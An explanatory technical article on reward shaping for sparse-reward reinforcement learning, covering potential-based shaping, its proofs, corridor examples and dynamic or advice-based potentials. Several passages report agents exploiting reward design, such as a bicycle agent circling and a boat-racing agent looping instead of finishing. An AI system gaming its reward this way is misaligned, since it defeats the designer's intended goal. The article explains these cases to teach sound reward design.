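# Reward shaping and reward smoothing for reinforcement learning with sparse goals

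## Reward, learning and the difficulty of a sparse goal

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a number, the reward, that it receives after each action. The designer specifies the goal through the reward, and the simplest way to do so is to give 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for everything else. Such a reward is hard to get wrong because it leaves the agent to work out how to reach the goal, but an agent that never reaches the goal by chance has nothing to learn from.

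Reward shaping and reward smoothing are two remedies for sparse rewards. Shaping adds rewards along the way, for instance for getting closer to the goal. Smoothing spreads the existing reward over nearby moments or states. Both change what the agent learns from, so the designer has to check whether the agent will still learn the behaviour that does best under the original reward. The same changes also matter in inverse reinforcement learning, where an observer watches behaviour and tries to infer the reward behind it.

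### How an agent learns from reward

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines it with five parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s' | s, a) of reaching state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state.

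In one episode, from a starting state to an end, the agent collects rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on. Its return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

so a reward counts for less with every step of delay. Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sense of the scale: with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the episode breaks off at any given step. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected return, and a problem may have several.

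Two functions keep account of expected return. V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. V* and Q* are the same quantities under optimal behaviour, and V* obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

V*(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ · (expected V* of the next state) ]

Anyone who knows Q* has solved the problem, since taking the action with the highest Q* in every state is optimal.

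Q-learning estimates Q* from experience. The agent keeps a table with one entry for each pair of state and action, usually all zeros at the start. After a move from s to s' with reward r, it shifts one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a) ]

Here η is the learning rate, and the maximum is over the actions a' available in s'. The bracketed term measures how far the old estimate is from the reward just received plus the best estimate at the next state. The method therefore learns estimates partly from other estimates, which is called bootstrapping. With a small probability ε the agent takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest entry. The table converges to Q* if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

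Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly. In the basic version, REINFORCE, the agent plays out an episode and then changes the probability of each action it took in proportion to the return that followed. A high return makes all the actions in the episode more likely, including those that didn't help. Over many episodes, the useful actions become more likely relative to the useless ones.

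A table with a row per state is infeasible when the states are camera images or the joint angles of a robot, so a neural network replaces it. What the agent learns in one state then carries over to similar states, but convergence is no longer guaranteed. Adjusting the network for one state also shifts its estimates for others, including the estimates used as targets. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a small example, due to Baird, in which every reward is zero and the correct value of every state is zero, yet the parameters grow without limit. Learning can diverge in this way when it combines function approximation, bootstrapping, and data from a policy other than the one being learned. A common remedy is to compute the targets from a frozen older copy of the network. In policy-gradient methods, the network outputs the action probabilities directly.

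### A corridor with one paying cell

In one example, an agent moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. It starts in cell 0 and can step left or right, but a step left from cell 0 leaves it where it is. Entering cell 5 ends the episode and gives a reward of 1. Every other move gives a reward of 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

The Bellman equation lets us compute the values backwards from the far end. From cell 4, the agent receives the reward after one step, so V*(4) = 1. From cell 3, it needs one more step, so V*(3) = 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the value is multiplied by 0.9 again for each cell further back. A step to the left reduces the discounted reward further, because the agent has to walk back.

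| Cell | V*, which equals Q* for a step right | Q* for a step left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6561 | 0.5905 |
| 1 | 0.729 | 0.5905 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.6561 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.81 |

Without discounting (γ = 1), every entry in both columns would be 1, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually. The values would then not favour either direction.

An untrained agent's table holds only zeros. While the agent moves among cells 0 to 4, the bracket in the Q-learning rule is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0, so no entry changes. The first entry to change is the one for stepping right from cell 4, when the agent first succeeds. With η = 1, it becomes 1. If the agent then walks straight down the corridor in each episode, the entry for stepping right from cell 3 becomes 0.9 in the next episode, and the entry for cell 2 becomes 0.81 in the one after that. The nonzero values spread back one cell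 per episode, and *Reinforcement Learning* tabulates the same pattern for a corridor of three cells. REINFORCE also learns nothing from episodes that fail. If episodes are cut off after five moves, an agent that flips a coin at each step succeeds in one episode out of 32. In the other 31 the return is 0, so the rule multiplies every adjustment by zero.

How long the first success takes depends on details unrelated to the reward. Without a cut-off, the coin-flipping agent needs 30 moves on average to reach cell 5. A Q-learning agent with a table of zeros has to break ties between actions. If its code always takes the first action on the list, that action is "left", and ε is 0.1, then it steps right only one time in twenty and needs about 2.9 million moves on average. The layout also matters. If every step left returned the agent to cell 0, the coin-flipper would need 62 moves on average to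 reach a goal five cells away, and more than 10¹⁵ for a goal fifty cells away.

A reward that never varies gives the learner no information about where the goal is, even if the reward isn't zero. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a task in which the state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the row matches a target. With n above 40 there are more than a trillion possible rows, and a standard learner never receives any reward but −1. In the paper's experiment, a deep Q-network, which is Q-learning with a neural network, solved the task only up to n = 13. If a table of value estimates starts at zero, a constant −1 does encourage exploration, because the estimates for moves already tried fall below those for untried moves. This helps in the corridor but not among a trillion rows.

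### Sparse in space and sparse in time

A sparse reward is a task reward that is zero (or some other constant) almost everywhere. The task reward defines the goal and is used to judge the trained agent. In *Spatial but Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, Vastola and Rajan (2026) distinguish two kinds of sparsity. A reward is spatially sparse when few actions earn much of it, and the "space" need not be physical. It is temporally sparse when it comes only after a sequence of actions, so that the agent cannot tell which of them led to the reward.

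Their model sets the width of the reward and the number of steps in an episode separately. An agent pursues a target by choosing a series of velocities, and most of its score depends on where it ends up. The reward around the target is bell-shaped, and the agent has to stop within a distance of about 1/√κ to score well. A larger κ makes the bell narrower. An episode can have one velocity or many, whatever the value of κ.

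The corridor has both kinds of sparsity, rare reward and delayed reward, but they can be separated. If the agent picks all five moves at once and is told immediately whether they lead to cell 5, the delay is gone, but 31 of the 32 possible strings of lefts and rights still get no reward. If it instead makes the moves one at a time and receives, at the end, 0.2 for every attempted step to the right, only one string gets no reward, but the agent has to work out which of its five decisions produced the total. *Read and Reap the Rewards* (2023) contains a larger example of this second case, with altered versions of the Atari games tennis, Breakout and Pac-Man that give the final score as reward only when the game is over. A player who scores often still gets a reward in nearly every game, but very late.

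The distinction matters because the two kinds call for different help. The agent needs an incentive to go to the right region when few outcomes are rewarded, and a way to divide credit among its actions when the reward comes late. How much each kind slows learning is a separate question, though the title of Vastola and Rajan's paper gives the answer for their model.

Other papers use "sparse" and "delayed" inconsistently. In *Attention-Based Reward Shaping for Sparse and Delayed Rewards* (2025), a delayed reward comes only at the end of the episode, while a sparse reward is neither immediate nor held back until the end. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes two senses of "delayed reward". In the first, the designer puts all the reward in the final step, as in chess, where scoring each move is hard but scoring the result is easy. This usually makes exploration difficult.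 In the second, each step has its own reward but the reward arrives late, which tends to slow learning without affecting the agent's final performance.

### Ways of changing a reward

Shaping and smoothing belong to a larger family of techniques whose names overlap. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Ibrahim, Mostafa and colleagues, 2024) reports that "reward shaping" is the most common name for reward design methods in general. It is more useful to sort the techniques by what each does to the task reward R. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) does this for rewards that change during training, using four classes labelled C1 to C4, which are the review's own labels and not standard terms. The same approach works equally well for rewards that stay fixed.

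Shaping (C1) adds a term F to the reward R, so the agent trains on R + F while the designer still judges it by R. Replacement (C2) swaps R for something else, such as a model of human preferences. Redistribution (C3a) moves reward between the time steps of an episode without changing the episode's total. Goal relabelling (C3b) changes the goal by which a stored episode is judged, then recomputes the reward. Bahrpeyma's remaining class, C4, leaves the reward unchanged and instead alters, for example, how the agent selects actions or which tasks it practises.

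| Change | What happens to the task reward | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Shaping | Stays, with an addition | 1 for entering cell 5, plus 0.1 for each step right |
| Smoothing over states | Spreads to neighbouring states | 1 for entering cell 5, 0.5 for cell 4, 0.25 for cell 3 |
| Redistribution | Moves between time steps, same total | 0.2 for each move of a five-move success |
| Goal relabelling | Recomputed for another goal | An episode that stops in cell 3 counts as a success at reaching cell 3 |
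| Replacement | Disappears | A learned model scores every move |

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) introduces redistribution and proves that it leaves the optimal policies unchanged. The paper defines the return as a plain sum of rewards, and its algorithms assume γ = 1. In the corridor, five rewards of 0.2 still add up to 1, but with γ = 0.9 they raise the return of the direct walk from 0.6561 to about 0.82, because most of the reward now arrives earlier. The proof therefore does not apply as it stands to a discounted problem.

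Goal relabelling, the method of Andrychowicz and colleagues, requires a policy that takes both the state and the goal as inputs, and a learning method, such as Q-learning, that can use data from attempts at other goals. The agent can then learn how to reach cell 3 from an episode that aimed for cell 5 but stopped in cell 3. With relabelling, the deep Q-network that had stalled at 13 bits solved the bit-flipping task for up to 50 bits. Relabelling changes the episode's total reward because it turns a failure into a success.

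This scheme has no separate class for smoothing. Spreading a reward over time while keeping the total fixed is redistribution. Spreading it over neighbouring states, as a smaller κ does in the pursuit model, is a mild form of replacement, because it replaces a sharp reward with a blurred one.

Formally, replacing a reward R with any new reward R' is a case of shaping, because R' = R + F with F = R' − R. In practice, the two differ in whether the designer has R. In shaping, R is known and stays in the training signal, so the designer can check whether adding F changes which policies are optimal. When a reward is learned from human preferences, there may be no R to subtract. Adding F can change the optimal policies in general, but it provably does not when F is the discounted difference of a potential function, which assigns a number to each state.

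## Adding reward without changing the optimal behaviour

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, because it collected reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and received no penalty on the other half. They wrote, "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function" (quoted in Klassen's 2016 lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

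The same thing happens in the six-cell corridor if the agent gets a bonus of 1 for every step right and no penalty for steps left, on top of the task reward of 1 for entering cell 5. An agent that walks straight to the goal collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.6561 ≈ 4.10 in bonuses and 0.66 for the goal, about 4.75 in all. An agent that walks to cell 4 and then steps back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever collects 3.44 on the way and 3.11 afterwards. That totals about 6.55, so the best policy under the altered reward never reaches the goal.

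Making the bonus smaller can help. For an agent in cell 4, finishing is worth 2 (the bonus and the task reward) and stepping back and forth is worth 4.74. Finishing becomes the better choice once the bonus drops below about 0.27, so a bonus of 0.1 per step right does no harm here. With γ = 0.99, though, the threshold falls to about 0.02, so a bonus of 0.1 keeps the agent away from the goal. Without discounting, a designer can't rely on a large goal reward to prevent this looping. In Klassen's example, every step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and a step in the right direction gives an extra 3. The agent therefore gains 1 each time it steps forward and back, and it can repeat this until it has more than 100.

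*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which deals with rewards written by language models, also notes that bonuses given at every step can favour longer episodes or a delayed finish. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change the agent's preferred route, for instance by making a detour past the milestone worthwhile.

### The theorem and its proof

An obvious repair is to charge the agent for retreating as well as paying it for progress. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the form that this has to take. The designer picks a potential function Φ and adds the following bonus to the reward for moving from s to s':

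F(s, s') = γΦ(s') − Φ(s)

The theorem is that R + F and R have the same optimal policies for any potential function and any transition probabilities, a property called policy invariance.

The proof needs only a sum. Take an episode that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_T. The bonuses, each with its discount, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

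The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives in s₁, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. The same goes for every later state except the last. After the cancellations, only two terms remain:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks towards zero along with γᵀ, provided that Φ is bounded. In a task that ends, the designer removes the first term by giving the end state a potential of 0. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't influence where it starts. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy doesn't change. This also holds when transitions are random, because the cancellation happens within each episode, whichever transitions occur.

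Φ must be bounded, because an unbounded potential can change which behaviour is optimal. Suppose a corridor extends endlessly to the right, cell n has potential (1/0.9)ⁿ, and γ = 0.9. Each step right then earns a bonus of 0, so an agent that starts in cell 0 and walks right forever collects no bonus. An agent that stays near cell 0 collects a discounted total of −1, so the bonus favours walking right.

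The same sum works from any state s and any first action a, which gives the relation between the two sets of values:

Q*(shaped)(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The subtracted number depends on the state, not the action, so the same action has the highest value on both sides. Klassen adds that the relation holds for the Q-function of every policy. If a policy falls 0.05 short of the best return under R + F, it also falls 0.05 short under R. An agent that learns a fairly good policy from the shaped reward therefore has a fairly good policy for the task.

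The word "potential" comes from physics, where the work done against gravity depends only on where a path starts and ends. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) formalises this analogy with a calculus on Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the potential-based bonus is the gradient of Φ.

The theorem holds however poorly Φ is chosen. A potential that rises with distance from the goal would penalise every step in the right direction, but the optimal policies would stay the same. The theorem does not guarantee that an agent will find them quickly. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proved that, for Q-learning with a table, shaping is equivalent to starting the table from Φ instead of from zeros. The theorem also shows why it is difficult to infer a reward from behaviour, since R and R + F produce the same optimal behaviour.

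### The corridor with a distance potential

Let Φ be minus the distance to the goal, so it rises from −5 in cell 0 to 0 in cell 5. With γ = 0.9, the bonus for stepping from cell 0 to cell 1 is 0.9 × (−4) + 5 = 1.4.

| Cell | Φ | Bonus for a step right | Bonus for a step left | Shaped Q*, right | Shaped Q*, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 5.6561 | 5.5905 |
| 1 | −4 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 4.729 | 4.5905 |
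| 2 | −3 | 1.2 | −0.6 | 3.81 | 3.6561 |
| 3 | −2 | 1.1 | −0.7 | 2.9 | 2.729 |
| 4 | −1 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 2 | 1.81 |

Shaping adds a cell's distance to the goal to the value of every action in that cell, so the difference between the values of moving right and moving left does not change. The agent now gets a reward signal from its first move.

With discounting, an agent can earn shaping reward by going round in a loop, as Bahrpeyma points out. In the table, the loop from cell 0 to cell 1 and back earns 1.4 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = 0.95, and even walking into the wall at cell 0 earns 0.5. Without discounting, each step right brings +1 and each step left −1, so a loop earns nothing. People sometimes use this to explain the theorem, but the explanation fails when rewards are discounted.

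These gains don't change the optimal policy, because the loop also delays the bonuses that follow it. From cell 0, the discounted bonuses on any path to the goal add up to 5. An agent that first makes the loop is back in cell 0 two steps later, when the same 5 is worth only 0.81 × 5 = 4.05. This loss of 0.95 cancels the 0.95 gained from the loop. The bonuses also total 0.95 / (1 − 0.81) = 5 if the agent repeats the loop for ever, and 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 if it bumps into the wall for ever. Walking to the goal gives the same total plus the discounted task reward of 0.6561, which is the only difference in return between these policies.

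In general, a loop of n steps that starts and ends in state s earns a total shaping reward of −(1 − γⁿ)Φ(s), which has the opposite sign to Φ(s). A designer who sees an agent collect positive bonuses on a loop therefore can't conclude that the shaping is faulty without comparing whole returns.

### Bonuses of any other form

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which is easy to overstate. Among bonuses that depend on the transition, only the potential-based ones are safe if the designer assumes nothing about the task. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant is safe too, but that adds no guidance.)

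The argument, in outline, starts by supposing that every endless route from a state s collects the same total of discounted bonuses, C(s). For the totals to agree, a step from s to s' must carry the bonus C(s) − γC(s'), which is potential-based with Φ = −C. So if F is not potential-based, two routes from some state must collect different totals. Suppose the agent can choose between those two routes in a world where the task reward R slightly favours the one with the smaller bonus total. If the margin is smaller than the difference in bonuses, R + F makes the wrong route optimal.

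The argument shows that every such bonus does harm in some world, but not necessarily in the designer's own task. A penalty of 5 for every step left isn't potential-based, yet it does no harm in the corridor, because the optimal policy never steps left. In a building where the route to the goal starts by going left, the same penalty could keep the agent from setting out. Likewise, the bonus of 0.1 per step right is harmless when the goal is worth 1 and harmful when it is worth less than about 0.37.

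A designer usually knows something about the world, but this knowledge often doesn't make more bonuses safe. The original proof that only potential-based bonuses are safe in every case assumes that any action might lead from any state to any other. Jenner and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a weaker assumption, which they call distinguishing actions. It requires that if two different states could follow the present one, different actions could lead to them. Even a grid in which the agent moves only between neighbouring cells can meet this condition, so the conclusion still holds there if the designer doesn't know where the walls are.

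A designer who knows all the transition probabilities can go beyond potential-based shaping. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes all the changes to a reward that preserve the optimal policies of a given task. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives a simple example for tasks that never end, which is a bonus with the same expected size for every action in every state. Checking this condition requires the transition probabilities, which are often unknown in reinforcement learning. Potential-based shaping is appealing because it requires no such check.

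### What the guarantee depends on

The cancellation in the proof requires the potential of a state to stay fixed between the agent's arrival and its departure. Suppose the potential of cell 4 alternates between 10 and 0, while every other potential is 0. If the agent steps from cell 3 into cell 4 when the potential is 10, it receives a shaping reward of 9. One step later the potential is 0, and the agent steps back with no penalty. Repeating this loop forever gives a return of about 47, while going on to the goal after the first 9 gives 9.9. Potentials that change can be safe, but only if the value subtracted when the agent leaves a state is the same potential that was used when it arrived.

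The bonus must also use the same discount factor as the learner. It is tempting to write the bonus as plain progress, Φ(s') − Φ(s), and leave out γ. If the bonus uses a factor γ' and the agent learns with γ, then

γ'Φ(s') − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s') − Φ(s)] + (γ' − γ)Φ(s')

Adding γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s', where Φ is the potential and γ is the discount factor, leaves the optimal policy unchanged. If the designer multiplies Φ(s') by a different factor γ', the agent also receives an extra reward of (γ' − γ)Φ(s') for being in s'. Nothing cancels this extra reward, so it can change the optimal policy. Omitting the factor is the same as setting γ' to 1, so with γ = 0.9 the extra reward is a tenth of the potential of s' at every step.

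Whether omitting γ matters depends on the potential. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, omitting γ adds a small penalty for being far away, and the agent still hurries to the goal. Suppose instead that Φ is the number of cells from the start, with 0 in the goal cell. An agent in cell 4 that enters the goal gives up a potential of 4 and earns the task reward of 1, so finishing is worth −3. Without γ, stepping back and forth between cells 4 and 3 is worth about −0.53, so the agent never enters the goal. With γ, stepping back and forth is worth −4, so finishing is better. Grześ reaches the same conclusion with a different proof, based on how often a policy visits each state. Without γ, the designer would have to tune the bonus to the particular transition probabilities.

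Episodes that end need more care than Ng and colleagues gave them, and the main result here is Grześ's. The shaped return of an episode that stops in s_N after N steps is

original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The middle term depends on where and when the episode ends, which depends on what the agent does. In Grześ's example, an agent can step into either of two goals. One has a task reward of 0 and a potential of 1000, and the other has a task reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The starting state has a potential of 0. The shaped rewards are therefore 1000γ and 100 + 10γ, so for any γ above 10/99, or about 0.1, the agent goes to the goal with no task reward.

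With discounting, added reward can change the optimal behaviour even in a task with only one goal. Suppose we add a reward of 0.2 to every step in the corridor, including the last. In a task that never ends, this would be harmless, because it is equivalent to a potential of −2 in every state: 0.9 × (−2) + 2 = 0.2. But in the corridor, an agent in cell 4 now gets 1.2 for finishing and 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 for wandering forever. Setting the potential of cell 5 to 0 fixes this. The bonus for the last step becomes 2, so finishing is worth 3, which is 1 more than wandering, as it was under the task reward alone.

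Setting Φ(s_N) = 0 works for any number of goals. Grześ had earlier proposed setting the final bonus to zero instead of the final potential, but shows that this fails because the same imbalance can arise between the states just before the goals. Under the correct rule, if the potential has risen all the way to the goal, the last bonus removes all of it on arrival. This can look perverse, but it stops the accumulated credit from influencing the choice of goal.

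The rule also covers episodes that a time limit cuts short. Suppose that the corridor has a limit of five moves, the learner treats the cut-off as the end of the episode, and Φ is again the number of cells from the start, with 0 in the goal cell. An agent that walks straight to the goal gets 0.66. An agent that wastes its first move on the wall and then walks right is in cell 4 when time runs out. If that cell keeps its potential of 4, the agent gets 0.9⁵ × 4 ≈ 2.36, which is more than it would get for reaching the goal. The potential therefore has to be 0 in whatever state the episode stops, although the same state can keep its ordinary potential in episodes that pass through it.

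Without discounting, giving all the goals the same constant potential doesn't change the optimal behaviour, because no factor γᴺ makes the potential's effect on the return depend on the length of the episode. Klassen adds that in this case every policy must eventually reach the end of the episode with probability 1, since otherwise the sum in the proof may not converge.

The same problem arises when several agents learn together. Potential-based shaping normally preserves a game's Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own strategy alone. Grześ examines a two-step game in which two agents can end up with a reward of 10, 9 or −10. Assigning a large enough potential to the −10 ending creates a new equilibrium in which both agents head for it.

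Finally, the theorem takes the task reward as given. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes an agent in a boat-racing game that went round in circles instead of finishing the race. Unlike in the bicycle example, the fault lay in the game's own reward, so a potential-based bonus would have left the circling optimal. Similarly, if the corridor's bonus of 1 per step right were part of the task reward, the distance potential would raise the return for finishing from 4.75 to 9.75 and the return for stepping back and forth from 6.55 to 11.55. Stepping back and forth would still be better. A designer who has specified the wrong goal needs to change which policies are optimal, and potential-based shaping can't do that.

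### Advice about actions

A potential over states can express that cell 4 is a better place to be than cell 3. Sometimes the designer's knowledge is about actions instead, for example that it is usually right to step right. Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to potentials Φ(s, a) over pairs of state and action. In the version called look-ahead advice, the bonus is

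F = γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a)

where a' is the action that the agent takes next. The bonuses cancel as before, and with a terminal potential of 0 they leave −Φ(s₀, a₀). This time the remainder isn't the same for every policy, because the agent chooses a₀. The relation between the values becomes

Q*(shaped)(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s, a)

and the subtracted number can now change which action comes out on top.

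The effect can be the opposite of what the designer wanted. In the corridor, suppose the designer tries to encourage walking towards the goal by setting Φ to 1 for every step right and 0 for every step left. In cell 0, the shaped value of stepping right is then 0.6561 − 1 = −0.3439, and the shaped value of stepping left is 0.5905. Left has the higher shaped value in all the other cells too, so an agent that took the action with the highest shaped value would walk away from the goal.

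The agent therefore has to add the potential back when it chooses. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) gives the rule: in state s, take the action with the highest value of

Q*(shaped)(s, a) + Φ(s, a)

This sum equals Q*(s, a), so the choice is optimal for the task. The learner needs the same rule during training, when its estimates are still poor. If the table starts with zeros, the sum is just Φ, so the rule selects a step right on the first move. The advice guides the learner through this choice of action, whereas the bonus itself favours a step left. A step right followed by another step right earns 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, while a step left followed by a step right earns 0.9.

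The correction must also stay in place after training. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), the potential's effect must be removed from the final Q-values. This is simple when the Q-values are stored in a table, but REINFORCE has no Q-values to correct.

Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015) devised a method for turning any bonus into a potential-based one, using a potential that depends on the state, the action and the time. This seemed to offer a way around the converse theorem. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* recounts how Behboudian and colleagues (2022) then showed that the conversion can change the optimal policy. The converse theorem gives a reason to expect this, because an arbitrary bonus that keeps its full effect on the return can favour one route over another, and in some tasks it will favour the wrong one.

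## Added rewards that change during training

A designer who fixes the potential before training can use only what is known then. As the agent learns, it estimates the value of each state more accurately, unfamiliar states become familiar, and a person giving advice may revise that advice after watching the agent. As Bahrpeyma points out, guidance that helps early on may later become uninformative or need correcting.

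Many methods therefore let the added reward change during training. This risks letting the agent collect a reward for entering a state without an offsetting penalty for leaving it, as happened in the corridor when the potential of cell 4 alternated between 10 and 0.

### Potentials with a time index

Devlin and Kudenko (2012) found the form that avoids this. Let Φₖ be the potential in force at step k. For a move from s at step k to s' at step k + 1, the added reward is

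F = γΦₖ₊₁(s') − Φₖ(s)

Over an episode, the discounted bonuses cancel as they do for a fixed potential. The agent gains γΦ₁(s₁) when it arrives in s₁ and loses the same amount, after discounting, when it leaves. Both terms use the potential from step 1, so they cancel even if the potential of s₁ has since changed. Only −Φ₀(s₀) remains, provided the potentials are bounded and any final state has potential 0. In the alternating corridor, an agent that enters cell 4 when the cell's potential is 10 receives 9. It loses 10 when it leaves, which one step of discounting reduces to 9.

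The terms cancel regardless of where the potential comes from, as long as Φₖ is known when the agent reaches step k. But the source affects what the guarantee covers, and Bahrpeyma distinguishes several cases. If Φₖ depends only on the state and the time, adding the time to the state turns the shaped problem into an ordinary Markov decision process, where the guarantee holds. If Φₖ depends on a summary of experience, such as visit counts or a belief about the environment, adding that summary to the state also works, provided the summary evolves as a Markov process.

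If Φₖ depends on the agent's value estimates, its current policy or its stored data, the enlarged state has to include all of these. Bahrpeyma warns that a result about this huge process, which differs from one learner to the next, doesn't automatically carry over to the original task. If the potential depends on the whole past and no shorter summary is enough to compute it, the guarantee covers only policies that take the whole past as input. The argument fails altogether if someone later recalculates the arrival potential with new information but not the departure potential.

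### When the agent learns from stored experience

That last mistake is easy to make because learners such as the deep Q-network store past moves in a replay buffer and train on them repeatedly. Suppose every potential in the corridor is 0 when the agent stores its first moves, and the designer later raises the potential of cells 0 to 4 to 10 but leaves the goal, cell 5, at 0. A program that updates only the potential of the cell the agent enters now gives every stored move among cells 0 to 4 a bonus of 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, and gives the move into the goal no bonus. Wandering forever is therefore worth 90, while finishing from cell 4 is worth 1.

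Updating both terms restores the correct ranking. Each ordinary move now gets a bonus of −1 and the last move gets −10, so wandering is worth −10 and finishing is worth −9. Finishing is better by 1, as it is under the task reward. At any one moment this is ordinary shaping with a fixed potential, but the values the agent is trying to learn change whenever the potential changes.

The program could instead keep both terms as it first recorded them. The bonuses then still cancel along the original episode, but the learner draws single moves from different periods. Suppose its estimates for cells 2 and 4 already reflect the new potential. In cell 3, an old step left with a stored bonus of 0 scores 0.9 × (0.81 − 10) ≈ −8.27. A recent step right with a bonus of −1 scores −1 + 0.9 × (1 − 10) = −9.1, so the step away from the goal scores higher only because it is older.

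A designer can reduce the problem by changing the potential slowly, or by holding it fixed for a period and emptying the buffer before each change, although emptying the buffer wastes data. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study that compares these options. One method learns potentials from a vision-language model, but Bahrpeyma could not determine from its published description whether it updates one term or both. Learners that train only on fresh experience avoid the storage problem, although their reward still changes.

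### Turning advice into a potential

Deciding which actions to reward is often easier than finding a potential that has the same effect. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues) gives an example without discounting. An expert wants to encourage the same action in two states, so they assign it a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from the first state to the second and the agent repeats it there, the difference in potential is 0, so the agent receives no added reward.

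Their method learns a potential from the advice. Let A(s, a) be the reward that the expert would like to give. Alongside its ordinary Q-values, the agent learns a second value function Φ(s, a), using −A as the reward. Once Φ is accurate, it satisfies

Φ(s, a) = −A(s, a) + γ · (expected Φ(s', a'))

The bonus γΦ(s', a') − Φ(s, a) therefore equals A(s, a) on average. If A is 1 for each step right and the agent walks straight down the corridor, Φ settles at −1 for the step from cell 4 and at −1.9 for the step from cell 3. The bonus for moving from cell 3 to cell 4 is then 0.9 × (−1) + 1.9 = 1, as the expert intended.

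As with look-ahead advice, the agent has to add the potential back when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that it should add the initial potential, Φ₀(s, a), so an agent that started Φ at zero would have nothing to add. They tested the method in a 20 × 20 grid, with advice to move right or down towards a goal in the far corner. Their agent learned faster than one without advice, while an agent that received the advice as a plain bonus became worse at reaching the goal. The method also outperformed four alternatives at balancing a pole on a moving cart.

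In *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, Behboudian and colleagues identified the error. The bonuses from step t onwards sum to −Φₜ(s, a), so Φ₀ is the right correction only for the very first action. After that, Φₜ is no longer zero and can differ between actions in the same state.

The earlier experiments had used only helpful advice. Behboudian and colleagues built a 2 × 2 grid in which the expert rewards moves away from the goal, and the original method failed to reach the optimal policy. Raising the initial rate of random actions from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 made no difference. Adding back the current Φₜ restored the optimal policy, but with good advice the repaired method learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Positive advice makes Φ increasingly negative. The agent's Q-values reflect bonuses from earlier values of Φ, which were closer to zero, while the correction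 uses the latest value, so the correction is too large and discourages the advised actions.

They then proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the task reward and Φ from the advice, and picks the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ falls from 1 to 0 over C episodes, after which the advice has no influence. PIES reached the optimal policy despite the bad advice, and with good advice it sped up learning in the larger grid and on the cart. However, the researchers tuned C to the quality of the advice, using 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one in the small grid. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't choose C this way.

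### The agent's own estimates as a potential

V* would make an informative potential, but anyone who has V* has already solved the task. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, use the agent's current estimate in its place:

Φ(s) = η · max over a of Q(s, a)

The constant η sets the strength of the shaping. The method computes both terms of the bonus from the current estimates, so it avoids the mismatch between old and new potentials.

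For a table of values and exact updates, Adamczyk and colleagues prove convergence when η lies between −1 and (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). The values converge to

Q*(s, a) − [η/(1 + η)] · V*(s)

so, as with any potential over states, the best action in each state stays the best.

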